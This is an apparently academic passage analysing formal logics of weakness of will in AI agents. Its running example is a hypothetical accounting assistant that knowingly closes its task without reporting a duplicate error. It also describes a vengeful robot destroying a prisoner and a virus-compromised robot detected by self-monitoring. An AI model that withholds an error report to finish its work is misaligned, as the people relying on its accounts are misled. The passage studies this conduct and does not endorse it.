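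The 2014 demonstration used a theorem prover called ShadowProver. Suppose the duplicate is entry 417, and the assistant believes that entry 417 is correct. An ordinary prover that treats belief like any other relation would swap one name for the other and wrongly conclude that the assistant believes the duplicate is correct. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe the technique that avoids this mistake. The program replaces each belief formula with a single opaque symbol, runs a fast ordinary prover on the result, applies the special rules for belief and obligation, and repeats. They did not prove that the algorithm derives everything it should and nothing else, but left that for future work.

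### The eight conditions

Under the 2014 definition, a robot is akratic if and only if its combined knowledge bases imply a certain set of formulas. Bringsjord and Giancola reprint the informal and formal conditions, which apply to the accounting assistant roughly as follows.

| | In words | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant believes that it ought to report | B(now, O(r/f)) |
| 2 | It desires to close the task | D(now, c) |
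| 3 | Closing the task rules out reporting | c → ¬r |
| 4 | It knows this | K(now, c → ¬r) |
| 5 | When it acts, its desire overrides its belief about its duty | Intends(t, c) ∧ ¬Intends(t, r) |
| 6 | It closes the task | c |
| 7 | It closes the task because of its desire | c follows from Γ together with D(now, c), but not from Γ without it |
| 8 | Later, it believes that it ought to have reported instead | B(later, O(r/f)) |

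Here "now" is the time of the reasoning, which is no later than either act, and Γ is a background set of formulas. The slides label condition 8 "Regret".

Condition 3 is redundant, because condition 4 implies it by R4. It is also weaker than its wording suggests, because c → ¬r is true of any assistant that does not report, even one that could easily have done both. The 2014 work calls this kind of conditional "notoriously inexpressive" and proposes a stronger one for a more advanced version of the calculus.

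A more important difference is that the formulas do not require the assistant to still hold its belief when it acts. The wording of condition 5 implies that it does, but the formula for condition 5 does not mention that belief, and the formula for condition 1 allows it to be earlier. Suppose the assistant believes at nine that it ought to report and already wants to close the task. At 11:45 it concludes that the bank will reverse the duplicate, so it drops the belief and closes the task. At one o'clock it learns that the bank did nothing, and believes again that it ought to have reported. All eight formulas can be true of this assistant, although it only changed its mind. Govindarajulu and colleagues later stated the principle that condition 1 needs, which is that the relevant beliefs and intentions are those an agent has at the time of the action.

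### Overriding a belief and acting from a desire

The verbal statement of condition 5 describes a contest between a desire and a belief, but the formula contains neither. It specifies only that the assistant intends to close the task and does not intend to report, which would also be true if the finance manager had ordered the assistant to close the task. The researchers acknowledge that they treat overriding as a "purely mechanical" structure, so they do not claim that the formula explains the contest.

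In the robot scenario, a desire has an intensity from 1 (slight) to 5 (irresistible). The definition cannot use this information because the operator D does not represent intensity. A desire at level 5 also suggests compulsion rather than weakness, and none of the eight conditions requires the agent to have been free to do otherwise.

Condition 7 tests whether the desire caused the act. The auditor checks whether "the assistant closes the task" follows from Γ and the desire, then removes the desire and checks again. If the conclusion no longer follows, the act resulted from the desire. Because the condition is about what can be proved, no formula of the calculus expresses it directly, and the definition states it outside the calculus.

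The test works in simple cases but depends on what else is in Γ. Suppose a housekeeping routine would have closed the task at 11:50 anyway. The conclusion then still follows after the auditor removes the desire, so the assistant does not count as akratic, even though its desire made it act. The same happens if Γ includes a log entry recording that the task was closed.

In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a similar deletion test to decide whether one effect is a means to another. In one example, someone throws a stone at a window. When the researchers delete the formulas that mention the stone and the window, the window no longer breaks. They say the test is less intuitive when two events involve the same objects, as when someone hits a window with a bat, and they call their definition "far from perfect".

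### The vengeful robot

The robot in the demonstration is a Nao, a small humanoid, which the researchers named Robert. They asked the audience to assume that enemy machines called sparkbots had knocked it over and seriously injured it, leaving it with a lasting desire to destroy any sparkbot it could. Bringsjord and Giancola reprint two sequences:

- In Sequence 1, Robert has orders to detain any sparkbot it meets. It immobilises one and proves to itself that it ought not to destroy the prisoner. Its desire for revenge then prevails, and it destroys the sparkbot.
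- In Sequence 2, the situation is the same, but a layered system of ethical reasoning connected to the robot's operating system controls it, and it leaves the prisoner unharmed.

The researchers also explain how such behaviour might arise without anyone designing it. In their model, engineers add modules over time to the robot's fixed base, the substrate. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module that was harmless by itself. Later it was assigned to handle detainees, and its handlers installed a second module after tests had apparently found no problems with it. The weakness comes from combining the two modules. The accounting assistant could acquire the same fault if one team installed a module that reports errors and another installed one that rewards an empty task list.

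The layers in Sequence 2 run from fast to slow. The first makes a shallow check of whether a situation needs moral reasoning. If it does, the next layer looks for a similar past case. If that doesn't give a confident answer, the robot uses the calculus, and the most expressive layer adds the stronger conditionals. The RAIR Lab, the Rensselaer laboratory behind this work, says on its website that the definition of akrasia helps because the robot needs to recognise akrasia and reason about acts it has not performed, so that it can conclude that hurting the prisoner would have been akratic.

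### Putting ethics in the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, make this design a general requirement. Every robot's operating system should contain an "ethical substrate" between any higher-level reasoning and the robot's sensors and motors. The substrate should approve every action and, ideally, every new or updated module. They compare ethical controls installed above that level to a car's speed limiter that the owner can switch off. Terrorists who stole a military robot with such controls could remove the controls and keep a working robot.

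The main example is set in 2084. A hospital company buys an "empathy" module for robots that care for dying patients. One patient, who has at most three months to live, has a six-year-old daughter who will probably end up on the streets. The robot finds a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the module recommends doing the same.

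A simplified version shows how to catch the problem. Each module comes with lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of what it knows. The relevant facts are these:

1. The empathy module requires the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
2. The patient needs money, so taking care of him means giving him money.
3. To give money, the robot must have money.
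4. It can get money only by selling drugs, because it is incapable of any other legal activity.
5. Selling drugs is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module passes inspection by itself, but a theorem prover given all the facts together finds an inconsistency. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use standard deontic logic to keep the example short, and acknowledge that the logic has problems. Breaking a rule is not a contradiction in that logic, so the check also has to assume that no required act may lead to a forbidden one.

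This kind of check detects conflicts between duties, but weakness of will is a conflict between a duty and a desire. "The assistant ought to report" and "the assistant desires to close the task" are consistent. To detect the danger in advance, the substrate would also need information about which acts the desire is likely to cause. If the module is a neural network, someone would have to get that information by studying the network, since the module's official list of duties would not include it.

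Correcting a fault might also be difficult. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest finding the smallest change that makes the formulas consistent, then carrying that change back into the modules. They describe this as the reverse of extracting formulas from a module, but neither process is routine for a neural network. They also say that they had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots, and that very few people are trained to verify such software formally. Their own architecture did not meet their requirement, because the robot consulted the ethical layers only when it judged a situation to be ethically charged.

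### What the demonstration can show

The robot demonstration shows that the researchers could state a theory of weakness of will precisely enough for a program to use. It also illustrates a plausible way for two acceptable modules to produce an unacceptable act. This is useful to engineers, who might otherwise test each module alone and assume the whole robot is safe.

It cannot show how likely this is. The researchers supplied the injury, the desire, the order and the rules, so the outcome shows what follows from their assumptions. In the vegan Pac-Man experiment, by contrast, the player had learned its own preferences, and the supervisor's failures over 1,000 games were not scripted. Sequence 2 also does not show that the layers would stop a desire nobody had anticipated, particularly if the first layer failed to detect that anything moral was at stake.

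Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes another demonstration with two Nao robots. Dieter Vanderelst programmed one to help the other, which stood in for a human. Changing only how the helper's logic calculated a single value made it competitive or aggressive instead. A successful run is therefore weak evidence of how an ethical robot would behave after a small fault or a deliberate alteration.

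Sequence 1 also does not show that the eight formulas meet the functional standard, because an engineer could make a Nao perform the sequence by remote control and the auditor could write down the same formulas.

### Self-control as detecting interference

In a 2015 follow-up, Bello and colleagues ask what a robot would need to control itself, without entering the debate about whether freedom is compatible with determinism. They start from research suggesting that people judge an act to be free when it is intentional, fits the agent's desires and is not constrained. They add that an agent must be aware of what it is doing. One of their examples is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove across town and killed his mother-in-law while apparently asleep, and was acquitted of murder.

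In their simulation, a virus has infected a robot that has a duty to help injured comrades. Whenever the robot finds one and forms the intention to help, the virus makes it attack instead. On the screen, the robot either gives an injured man a medical kit or pushes him over a ledge into lava. They outline three cases:

| Case | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Virus, no self-monitoring | It attacks the man |
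| Virus, with self-monitoring | It detects that it did not intend the attack and shuts itself down |
| No virus, with self-monitoring | It helps the man and recognises the act as its own |

In the first case, the logic also leads to an absurd conclusion. It assumes that agents intend whatever they knowingly do. The robot knows that attacking causes injury, so it appears to intend both to help and to harm.

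The monitoring rule resolves this by distinguishing the robot's own acts from bodily movements it did not intend. If the robot intends an act, sees itself performing it, and knows of nothing else that would have had the same result, it treats its intention as the cause. When it sees itself acting without a matching intention, it shuts itself off. This works only if the virus has left the robot in control of its power switch.

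The method detects compulsion rather than weakness of will. When the accounting assistant closes its task, it intends to close it and perceives itself doing so. Because the intention matches the act, the monitor would not flag a problem. A monitor for weakness would have to compare the act with the assistant's judgement about what it ought to do. Bello and colleagues call their results "relatively minor" compared with what remains to be done. They think a fuller account needs counterfactuals about what else the agent could have done, and weights for its reasons.

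### Does the calculus allow strict akrasia?

The rules of the calculus produce a contradiction when the auditor adds the facts about the accounting assistant, even though it seems to be the kind of agent that the 2014 definition should describe. The assistant has found an error and believes that it has. It really ought to report the error, and it believes that it ought to at 11:50, as it closes the task. The derivation below is this report's own, but it uses the rules as Bringsjord and Giancola reprint them, and treats the starred name as referring to the same agent.

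| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(t, f) | it believes that it has found an error |
| 2 | B(t, O(r/f)) | condition 1, with "now" set to 11:50 |
| 3 | O(r/f) | the obligation is real |
| 4 | K(t, Intends(t, r)) | lines 1 to 3 and R14 |
| 5 | Intends(t, r) | line 4 and R4 |
| 6 | ¬Intends(t, r) | condition 5 |
| 7 | Perceives(t, r) | line 5 and R13 |
| 8 | K(t, r) | line 7 and R1 |
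| 9 | r | line 8 and R4 |
| 10 | ¬r | conditions 3 and 6 |

Lines 5 and 6 already contradict each other, so R14 and R4 are enough to cause the problem. Lines 9 and 10 show that deleting condition 5 would not help. Under these rules, the assistant's judgement leads it to intend to report, and its intention guarantees that the report is sent.

The definition depends only on whether the robot's knowledge bases imply the eight formulas. Contradictory knowledge bases imply every formula, so they satisfy all the conditions except perhaps the second half of condition 7, which requires that something *not* follow. So the auditor might still be able to classify the assistant as akratic. But he could also prove that the report went out, so the encoding fails the inferential standard.

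The contradiction disappears if any of the three premises of R14 is missing:

- **The obligation is not real.** Huckleberry Finn wrongly believes that he ought to hand Jim over, so R14 does not make him intend to do it.
- **The agent does not believe that the condition holds.** An assistant that has not noticed the error can fail to report it, but this is ignorance.
- **The belief came earlier.** R14 requires the belief and the obligation to have the same time. An assistant that believed at nine that it would have a duty at 11:50 can act against that belief, but this is not yet strict akrasia.

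So the calculus allows strict akrasia only when the agent is mistaken about its duty. It can describe Huck, but not an agent that correctly judges what it ought to do and fails to do it, which is what most people mean by moral weakness.

The 2014 definition uses the calculus to derive what an irrational robot intends and does, so the rules have to be true of irrational robots as well. It is therefore not enough that R14 would be a reasonable ideal if the rules described how a rational agent reasons, although Bello and colleagues do say that inference in the calculus parallels "normative human reasoning".

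R13 also has a problem with time. As printed, it starts from an intention at t to act at t′, which may be later, and concludes that the agent perceives the act happening at t. An intention at nine to report at 11:30 would therefore result in a report at nine. The later time was probably dropped by mistake, but even if it were restored, an intention could never fail. In the virus scenario, the robot intends to help the injured man but does not manage to, whereas R13, R1 and R4 together imply that it does help him.

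### Later versions of the calculus

In 2015, Bello and colleagues reprinted R13 and R14 but also added a rule that weakens intentions. Under this rule, an intention leads to an act unless the part of the agent that produces actions is busy with a different act. The virus can then prevent the robot from helping. But R13 is still in the same list, so the contradiction remains.

Bringsjord and Giancola's slides of October 2019 also include both rules. In one of their later examples, a Nao robot can save someone by diving. It knows that diving would have a high payoff and is not obligatory. The prover derives that diving is beyond the call of duty, that the robot intends to dive, and that it dives. The step from intention to act needs no further premise, so the link that causes trouble for akrasia appears to be deliberate here.

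Govindarajulu and colleagues published a much smaller fragment of the calculus in December 2019. If an agent believes that it has an obligation under some condition and that the condition holds, it acquires a *goal*, even if the obligation is not real. No rule leads from a goal to an act, so the assistant can have the goal of reporting and still close the task without contradiction.

But the fragment has no operators for desire or intention, so it cannot express that the assistant closed the task on purpose or because it wanted to. Beliefs also "propagate forward in time", so if the assistant believes at nine that it ought to report, it still believes this at 11:50, even if it has since learned that no report is due. A logic of weakness must allow beliefs to end, because otherwise every change of mind would look like strict akrasia.

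### A repair

The simplest repair would be to treat R14 as a requirement of rationality, which an agent can violate. This removes the contradiction, but also any connection between the assistant's judgement and its behaviour. Even a strong-willed assistant could judge that it should report without forming the intention to do so.

A better repair, also this report's own proposal, is to replace R14 with two default rules like those in Horty's work on conflicting reasons:

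1. If the assistant believes that it ought to report, it intends to report, unless it intends something that it knows rules this out.
2. If the assistant desires to close the task, it intends to close it, unless it intends something that it knows rules this out.

The assistant knows that it cannot do both, so only one of the defaults can take effect, and a ranking determines which. The default from judgement ranks higher in a strong-willed assistant, while the default from desire ranks higher in a weak-willed one. The ranking gives "overriding" a definite meaning, which condition 5 does not.

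R13 also needs replacing. The 2015 rule can lead from an intention to an act, except when the agent is busy doing something else. Under a separate rule, an agent that intends an act *and performs it* would perceive itself performing it. Condition 1 should also require the assistant to hold the belief when it acts.

With these changes, the derivation above stops at line 3. The assistant believes it ought to report, but its stronger desire leads it to intend to close the task, and it does so. If the auditor removes the desire, the assistant intends to report and does. So Condition 7 works as intended, at least when no other cause would have closed the task.

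Default rules would fit the calculus's existing reasoning, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out is non-monotonic because it includes the event calculus. With default rules, however, a correct judgement would no longer guarantee a correct act. Engineers would have to show that the robot's duties override its desires in every situation it might face, which is a more useful check than whether its duties are consistent.

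The repaired logic would still need a condition for freedom, such as that the assistant is able to report at 11:50. It also takes the ranking as given. If the assistant reported an error last week and fails to report one today under the same rules, the auditor can record that the ranking changed but can't use the logic to explain why.

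## Do other formal models capture weakness better?

One way to keep the robot calculus consistent is to rank an agent's judgements and desires, so that a desire can outrank a judgement. Computer scientists in Amsterdam built an agent architecture around such a ranking in 2001. Logicians of agency have specified what an agent controls and knows when it breaks a rule, while psychologists and economists have modelled how preferences shift as a temptation gets closer. All of these models can describe an accounting assistant that closes its task at 11:50, but they differ on whether it still judges, at that moment, that it ought to report the error.

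### Ranking duties and desires

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with separate sets of rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, whose initials give the architecture its name. A rule such as f ⇒ r adds r to the agent's conclusions if f is already among them and ¬r is not. The agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override, and applies the sets of rules in order of priority. Each time a rule adds something, the agent returns to its beliefs to work out what follows. When no rule adds anything new, the conclusions go to a planner, which chooses the actions.

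The order of the sets defines the type of agent. An agent is "realistic" if its beliefs come first, as they do in six of the 24 possible orders. It is "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if they come after.

Suppose the assistant has found an error (f), has no earlier intentions, and has the rules below, where l stands for sending a late report.

| Set | Rule | Reading |
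|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | c ⇒ ¬r | if it closes the task, no report goes out by noon |
| Beliefs | r ⇒ ¬c | if it reports by noon, it does not close the task |
| Obligations | f ⇒ r | if it has found an error, it ought to report by noon |
| Obligations | ¬r ⇒ l | if it does not report by noon, it ought to report late |
| Desires | f ⇒ c | it wants the task closed, even with an error in it |

The two types of agent then reason as follows.

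| Step | Selfish assistant | Social assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It observes the error | f | f |
| It applies the set with priority | c | r |
| It works out what follows | ¬r | ¬c |
| It applies the remaining set | l (¬r blocks the rule for r) | nothing (¬c blocks the rule for c) |
| Conclusions | f, c, ¬r, l | f, r, ¬c |

The selfish assistant closes the task and plans a late report. The architecture handles this contrary-to-duty obligation without contradiction, and the assistant can take the late report into account before it acts. But nothing in its conclusions shows that it ought to have reported by noon. The rule f ⇒ r is still stored but produces nothing, much like the inactive knowledge in Aristotle's account of weakness.

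This looks more like a selfish agent than a weak one. Nothing in the assistant opposes the priority it gives to its desire. The programmer also sets the ranking once, before the assistant runs, so the assistant will close the task in every such conflict. We would usually expect a weak agent to fail to follow its judgement sometimes, but not always.

The auditor can add a symbol, j, for the judgement "reporting is what I ought to do, all things considered". A belief rule, f ⇒ j, produces the judgement, and the obligation rule becomes j ⇒ r. The selfish assistant now concludes f, j, c, ¬r and l, so it still holds the contrary judgement when it closes the task. These conclusions are consistent and have the structure of strict akrasia. However, the architecture's rules use only propositional logic, which treats j as a single symbol with no internal structure. In the program, only the rule j ⇒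 r connects j to reporting.

Changing the order can also produce the self-deceiving kind of weakness that Thero calls Greek. Broersen and colleagues give the example of an agent who wants a long holiday but cannot get time off work. If desires come before beliefs, the agent concludes that it will have the holiday anyway, which they call wishful thinking. If the assistant applies its desires first, then its obligations and then its beliefs, it concludes both c and r, and these block the two beliefs that would have revealed the conflict. It closes the task thinking it can still report by noon.

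In a "stable" agent, earlier intentions override both desires and obligations, so an assistant that intended to report at nine will report, even if it is selfish. If its desires outrank its intentions, it drops the plan. This resembles weakness in Holton's sense, but the architecture does not distinguish a resolution made to resist temptation from any other plan.

*BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) develops a later version of the architecture that is meant to make the reasoning behind adopting and prioritising goals explicit. An auditor would want a record of that reasoning, since selfishness, weakness or an old plan could each lead an agent to close the task.

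### Control and knowledge

Logics of agency are often called stit logics, after "seeing to it that". They represent time as a tree in which several possible futures branch off from each moment. An agent's choice rules out some of these futures. In a simplified notation, [a]r means that the assistant's choice guarantees r, whatever anyone else does.

John Horty used this framework to define what an agent ought to do. In his approach, as *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) explains, obligation comes from a dominance ordering over the available actions. One action dominates another if it turns out at least as well in every circumstance that the agent does not control, and better in at least one. With a finite set of actions, the agent ought to bring about whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. Suppose the auditor assigns these values:

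| Action | Bank leaves the duplicate | Bank reverses the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 4 |
| Close the task | 0 | 3 |

Reporting dominates closing, so the assistant ought to report. If an unnecessary report were worth only 2, neither action would dominate the other, and the assistant would have no duty to report.

This "ought" depends on the values of the outcomes, and the assistant may not know what it ought to do. Logicians therefore add knowledge to their models. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* gives the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused if they do not know how.

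*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (Broersen, 2010) uses what an agent knows to separate degrees of guilt. The degrees come from American criminal law, which treats knowingly causing harm differently from recklessly risking it. In Broersen's logic, actions take effect at the next moment, which is noon in this example. V means that a violation has occurred, K means that the assistant knows something, and □ means that something is settled whatever the assistant chooses.

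| Standard of guilt | Definition of the duty to report | The assistant commits a violation if |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | □(¬[a]r → [a]V) | its choice does not guarantee a report |
| Recklessness | □(¬K[a]r → [a]V) | it does not knowingly guarantee a report |
| Knowing omission | □(K¬[a]r → [a]V) | it knows that its choice does not guarantee a report |
| Knowing violation | □(K[a]¬r → [a]V) | it knowingly guarantees that there is no report |

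Broersen found the third standard, which he calls "knowingly recklessly", while working through the possible formulas. It falls between two standards that lawyers already recognise. It would apply to an assistant that knowingly lets noon pass without acting, while another program could still send the report. The eight-condition definition of robot akrasia does not cover this case, because it requires the agent to do something that rules out fulfilling its duty.

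The assistant can have any of these duties without knowing it. Broersen makes knowledge a requirement by replacing [a]V with K[a]V, so ignorance of the rule becomes an excuse. When the assistant closes the task knowing that this will prevent the report, the logic yields the following derivation, where X means "at the next moment".

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(K[a]¬r → K[a]V) | premise: the duty, which the assistant is aware of |
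| 2 | K[a]¬r | premise: it knowingly prevents the report |
| 3 | K[a]V | lines 1 and 2: it knowingly commits a violation |
| 4 | X K V | line 3: agents remember what they knowingly did |

The premises are consistent because no rule implies that an agent that knows its duty intends to fulfil it. Line 3 also comes close to a contrary judgement at the moment of action, because the assistant knows that it is breaking a rule as it closes the task.

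The logic can also express freedom, which the robot definition omits. In Broersen's basic sense, an act is "deliberate" only if its result was not already settled. A man who is thrown off a building and kills the person he lands on does not act deliberately, because he has no choice. The same is true of an assistant whose operating system closes every task at 11:50. Someone who sits beside a stranger on a train and infects him does have a choice, but may not know about the disease. Broersen therefore offers stricter definitions that also require the agent to know what it is doing. Logicians use the same idea of control to define regret.

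But someone can knowingly break a rule without being weak. A thief may know that theft is illegal and see nothing wrong with it. If V stands for a breach of the firm's rules, line 3 is true both of an assistant that respects those rules and of one that considers them pointless. K also applies only to true propositions, so the logic cannot describe Huckleberry Finn as knowingly doing wrong when he helps Jim. The calculus from Rensselaer had nearly the opposite limitation, since it could describe strict akrasia only in agents that were mistaken about their duty.

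The formulas also do not represent temptation. They would be the same if the assistant had closed the task out of spite, or at random. Broersen leaves goals and intentions, and with them the legal category of acting "purposefully", to future research. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) adds belief and intention to knowledge and obligation. A belief operator can represent Huck's mistake, and an intention operator can distinguish an aim from a side effect. Neither operator measures how strongly a desire pulls the agent towards an act.

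### Preferences that reverse

Psychologists have a simple equation for how temptation grows as a reward approaches. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a reward is

value = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The questionnaire in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* estimates k from 27 choices. For example, someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week must have a k of at least 0.25 per day.

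Suppose closing a task earns the assistant 10 points immediately, while reporting an error earns 15 points five days later, when the manager approves the corrected books. The assistant's k is 1 per day. Ten days before the end of the month, it considers what it would do if it found an error at month-end.

| Time of the comparison | Value of closing | Value of reporting | Preferred act |
|---|---|---|---|
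| Ten days before | 10 / (1 + 10) = 0.91 | 15 / (1 + 15) = 0.94 | Report |
| When it can act | 10 / (1 + 0) = 10 | 15 / (1 + 5) = 2.5 | Close |

The preference reverses nine days before the choice, when both options are worth exactly 1. An assistant with k below 0.1 would never reverse, because it would prefer reporting all along. An assistant that discounts exponentially would never reverse either, because each option would lose the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. An extra ten days would reduce both values by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

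George Ainslie bases his theory of weakness of will on the hyperbolic curve, which explains why people make plans and later abandon them without having learned anything new. But the equation yields only one value for each option at any one time. If that value represents what the assistant judges best, the assistant has changed its mind and now judges closing to be better. It might be inconsistent over time, and perhaps foolish, but it is not strictly akratic. This is close to Socrates' explanation in Plato's *Protagoras*, where nearby pleasures look larger than they are, as nearby objects do.

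If the value instead represents the strength of a desire, the equation doesn't specify which option the assistant judges better. A modeller could add a second valuation that ignores delay, under which reporting is always worth 15 and closing 10. The assistant would then judge reporting better but want more strongly to close. Mele describes this mismatch between evaluation and desire, but the discounting equation represents only the desire.

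*The Willpower Paradox* asks how someone whose strongest desire is to eat chocolate can also want to stop themselves from eating it. If all preferences are ranked on a single scale, the desire for chocolate should outweigh both the wish to resist and the long-term goal that wish serves.

In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which each option has a commitment value, which ranks the options the agent would commit to in advance, and a separate temptation value. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. Resisting temptation reduces its utility by the difference in temptation value between the most tempting option and the one it chooses. Suppose reporting has a commitment value of 10 and a temptation value of 1, while closing has 4 and 8. The assistant would choose closing, by 12 to 11. At nine o'clock it would therefore prefer to have its close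 command disabled, leaving only reporting, which has the higher commitment value. If the temptation value of closing were 6, the assistant would choose reporting, by 11 to 10, and resisting temptation would reduce its utility by 5.

This model represents both temptation and resistance, and a preference for fewer options gives observers evidence of the conflict. But it doesn't prove that the earlier ranking is a judgement the assistant holds at 11:50. A sceptic could also say that the total is the assistant's real preference, so closing the task is a compromise between two considerations rather than a failure.

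### Competing decision systems

The philosopher Julia Haas explains weakness by poor coordination between systems that choose in different ways. *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* draws on neuroscience and reinforcement learning to distinguish at least three:

- The **deliberative system** works out the likely consequences of each option.
- The **habitual system** relies on values learned from past experience, without working out the consequences again.
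- The **hardwired system** produces inbuilt responses such as fear and anger.

Experiments with rats help separate deliberation from habit. Researchers trained rats to press a lever for a reward, then made the reward unpleasant by pairing it with a noxious substance. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with longer training kept pressing. The usual interpretation is that the first group acted on the reward's present value and the second acted from habit.

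The assistant could have a similar structure. Suppose its planner assigns a value of 15 to reporting and −5 to closing the task, since closing it without a report will cause trouble. Its habitual system has learned from hundreds of ordinary tasks that closing is worth 10, and from a few reports that reporting is worth 2. If the habitual system takes control shortly before noon, the assistant closes the task while its planner still assigns a higher value to reporting.

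In this case the contrary valuation is still present at the moment of action. The two valuations are also separate states that engineers could look for in the program, so the model is a good candidate for meeting the functional standard. On Haas's account, a person in this position need not feel compelled, because the habit is as much the person's own as the deliberation is.

Her model also predicts that habitual weakness can correct itself. Davidson described a man who judges it better to stay in bed but gets up to brush his teeth. Haas suggests that he might do this once or twice, notice the unpleasant result and stop. How fast this happens depends on the learning rate. If the assistant moves its habitual value for closing halfway towards each new result, two bad experiences worth −5 bring it below the value for reporting. If it moves the value only a tenth of the way, it takes eight such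 experiences.

Other failures have different causes. The hardwired system can make people discard a series of actions that begins with a large loss, even if the series ends well. Haas uses this kind of "pruning" to explain Austin's diner, who calmly takes too much dessert. According to Haas's dissertation (2014), the different interactions produce kinds of weakness that are psychologically indistinguishable. If so, agents cannot reliably tell by introspection which kind they have.

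It is less clear that the planner's output counts as the agent's own judgement. People who drive to their old office out of habit make a slip, and they may not be thinking about where they ought to go. Strict akrasia requires the assistant to be aware of its judgement and to close the task intentionally, and a conflict between two numbers guarantees neither. The model may also describe two consistent agents instead of one weak one. Davidson proposed in 1982 that irrationality requires a mind with "semi-autonomous departments", one of which finds an act best while the other prompts a different act. Their conflict counts as an agent's weakness only if both departments belong to that agent.

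### Putting a causal model into a logic

A logic could use such a model to derive the ranking that the repaired robot calculus takes as given. The judgement would prevail whenever the planner is in control, and the desire would prevail whenever the habitual system is in control and favours closing the task. Suppose the habitual system takes control when less than fifteen minutes remain. The auditor could then explain why the assistant reported an error last week, when it had an hour to spare, but closed the task today.

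This would also distinguish a weak assistant from a selfish one. Given more time, the weak assistant would report, because its planner favours reporting, while the selfish one would still close the task, because its planner also favours closing it. Engineers can test this by rerunning both programs with an earlier starting time, but no such experiment follows from the formula Intends(t, c) ∧ ¬Intends(t, r).

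The logic would add a way to represent obligation, which the causal models lack. A discount rate does not distinguish breaking a duty from wasting an afternoon, and a planner's value of 15 does not show whether the assistant owes anyone a report. Stit logic can represent whether the assistant had control over a violation and knew about it, and contrary-to-duty rules specify what it should do afterward.

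*A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) combines belief with operators for attraction and repulsion, and uses them to define ambivalence, preference and being motivated. Its logic interprets formulas through belief bases, which are collections of the formulas an agent explicitly holds, so it is closer to a program's stored data than most possible-worlds semantics are. The logic could represent an assistant as ambivalent about closing its task. However, none of its five basic operators expresses obligation, so it would need an addition to represent moral weakness.

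Adding a causal model also risks fitting the explanation to the result. After the assistant has closed the task, someone can always choose a discount rate or a habitual value that would have made it do so. The numbers have to come from other observations and be stable enough to predict the next case. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* recommends testing whether a language model's k stays the same when the wording changes. If it does not, k describes a temporary state rather than a lasting trait, and a logic that treated it as fixed would give unreliable predictions.

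*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about fixing a divided program by making every other part defer to the one that issues judgements. The paper concerns epistemic akrasia, which means holding a conclusion while judging that one's reasons do not support it. In its central example, the process that keeps an agent's conclusions has better information than the process that assesses them, so deference would make the agent handle its conclusions worse.

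Opponents can reply that a trustworthy agent should not be disposed to ignore its own assessments, since it would ignore the correct ones just as readily. But the agent in the example drops most of its ill-founded conclusions and keeps most of its well-founded ones. Even when it keeps a conclusion despite judging against it, that judgement changes what it does before reporting. The paper therefore argues that opponents must explain why removing the agent's ability to tell well-founded conclusions from ill-founded ones would make it more competent. For the accounting assistant, the answer would depend on how often its planner is right about which errors it ought to report.

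## Can regret and guilt be defined in a logic?

Most of the models described so far cover events only until the accounting assistant closes its task. An agent's thoughts and feelings afterwards also matter to deontic logic, because some philosophers treat them as evidence of which obligations the agent had.

Suppose again that the manager's rule requires a report by noon, while the compliance officer forbids any message before evening. Assume that obeying the officer is the better choice, and that the assistant does so. The manager, relying on a wrong balance, delays a payment to a supplier. We would expect a person in the assistant's place to be sorry about the delay, even if they were sure they had chosen correctly, and to owe the manager an explanation that evening. Philosophers call this remaining regret and obligation a moral remainder.

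### Does regret show that the obligation survived?

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicts of obligation with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who finds that two of their beliefs cannot both be true gives one up as false and has no reason to miss it, but someone who can satisfy only one of two desires may still want the thing they gave up. Williams thought that obligations are more like desires in this respect. Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail, may believe that he acted for the best and still lie awake over it. A theory that deletes the "ought" he did not act on cannot explain his regret.

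Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), arguing that guilt about the unmet duty gives an agent a motive to prevent such conflicts in future. The agent could, for example, get the manager and the compliance officer to agree on their rules in advance. It would have less reason to do so if the conflict had cancelled the weaker duty.

The usual reply is that regret can be fitting even when no one has done wrong. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life can regret the loss without having broken a duty to preserve the leg. Guilt would be better evidence because it implies wrongdoing. But whether guilt is fitting after a dilemma is the point in dispute, and someone who thinks the officer's order cancelled the manager's rule will say it is not. The evening explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because the firm could have a separate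 rule that anyone who leaves the manager uninformed must say why.

The argument therefore depends on what regret and guilt consist of, and in particular on whether a broken obligation is part of either.

### A formula for regret

Lorini and Schwarzentruber's *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions* defines regret using stit logic, where [a]x means that agent a's choice guarantees x whatever the others do. The same notation works for groups, and [∅]x means that x holds whatever anyone does. In the table, i is any agent, x is any outcome, "others" means every agent except i, and K means "knows".

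| Formula | Definition | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| CHPᵢ x | x ∧ ¬[others]x | i could have prevented x |
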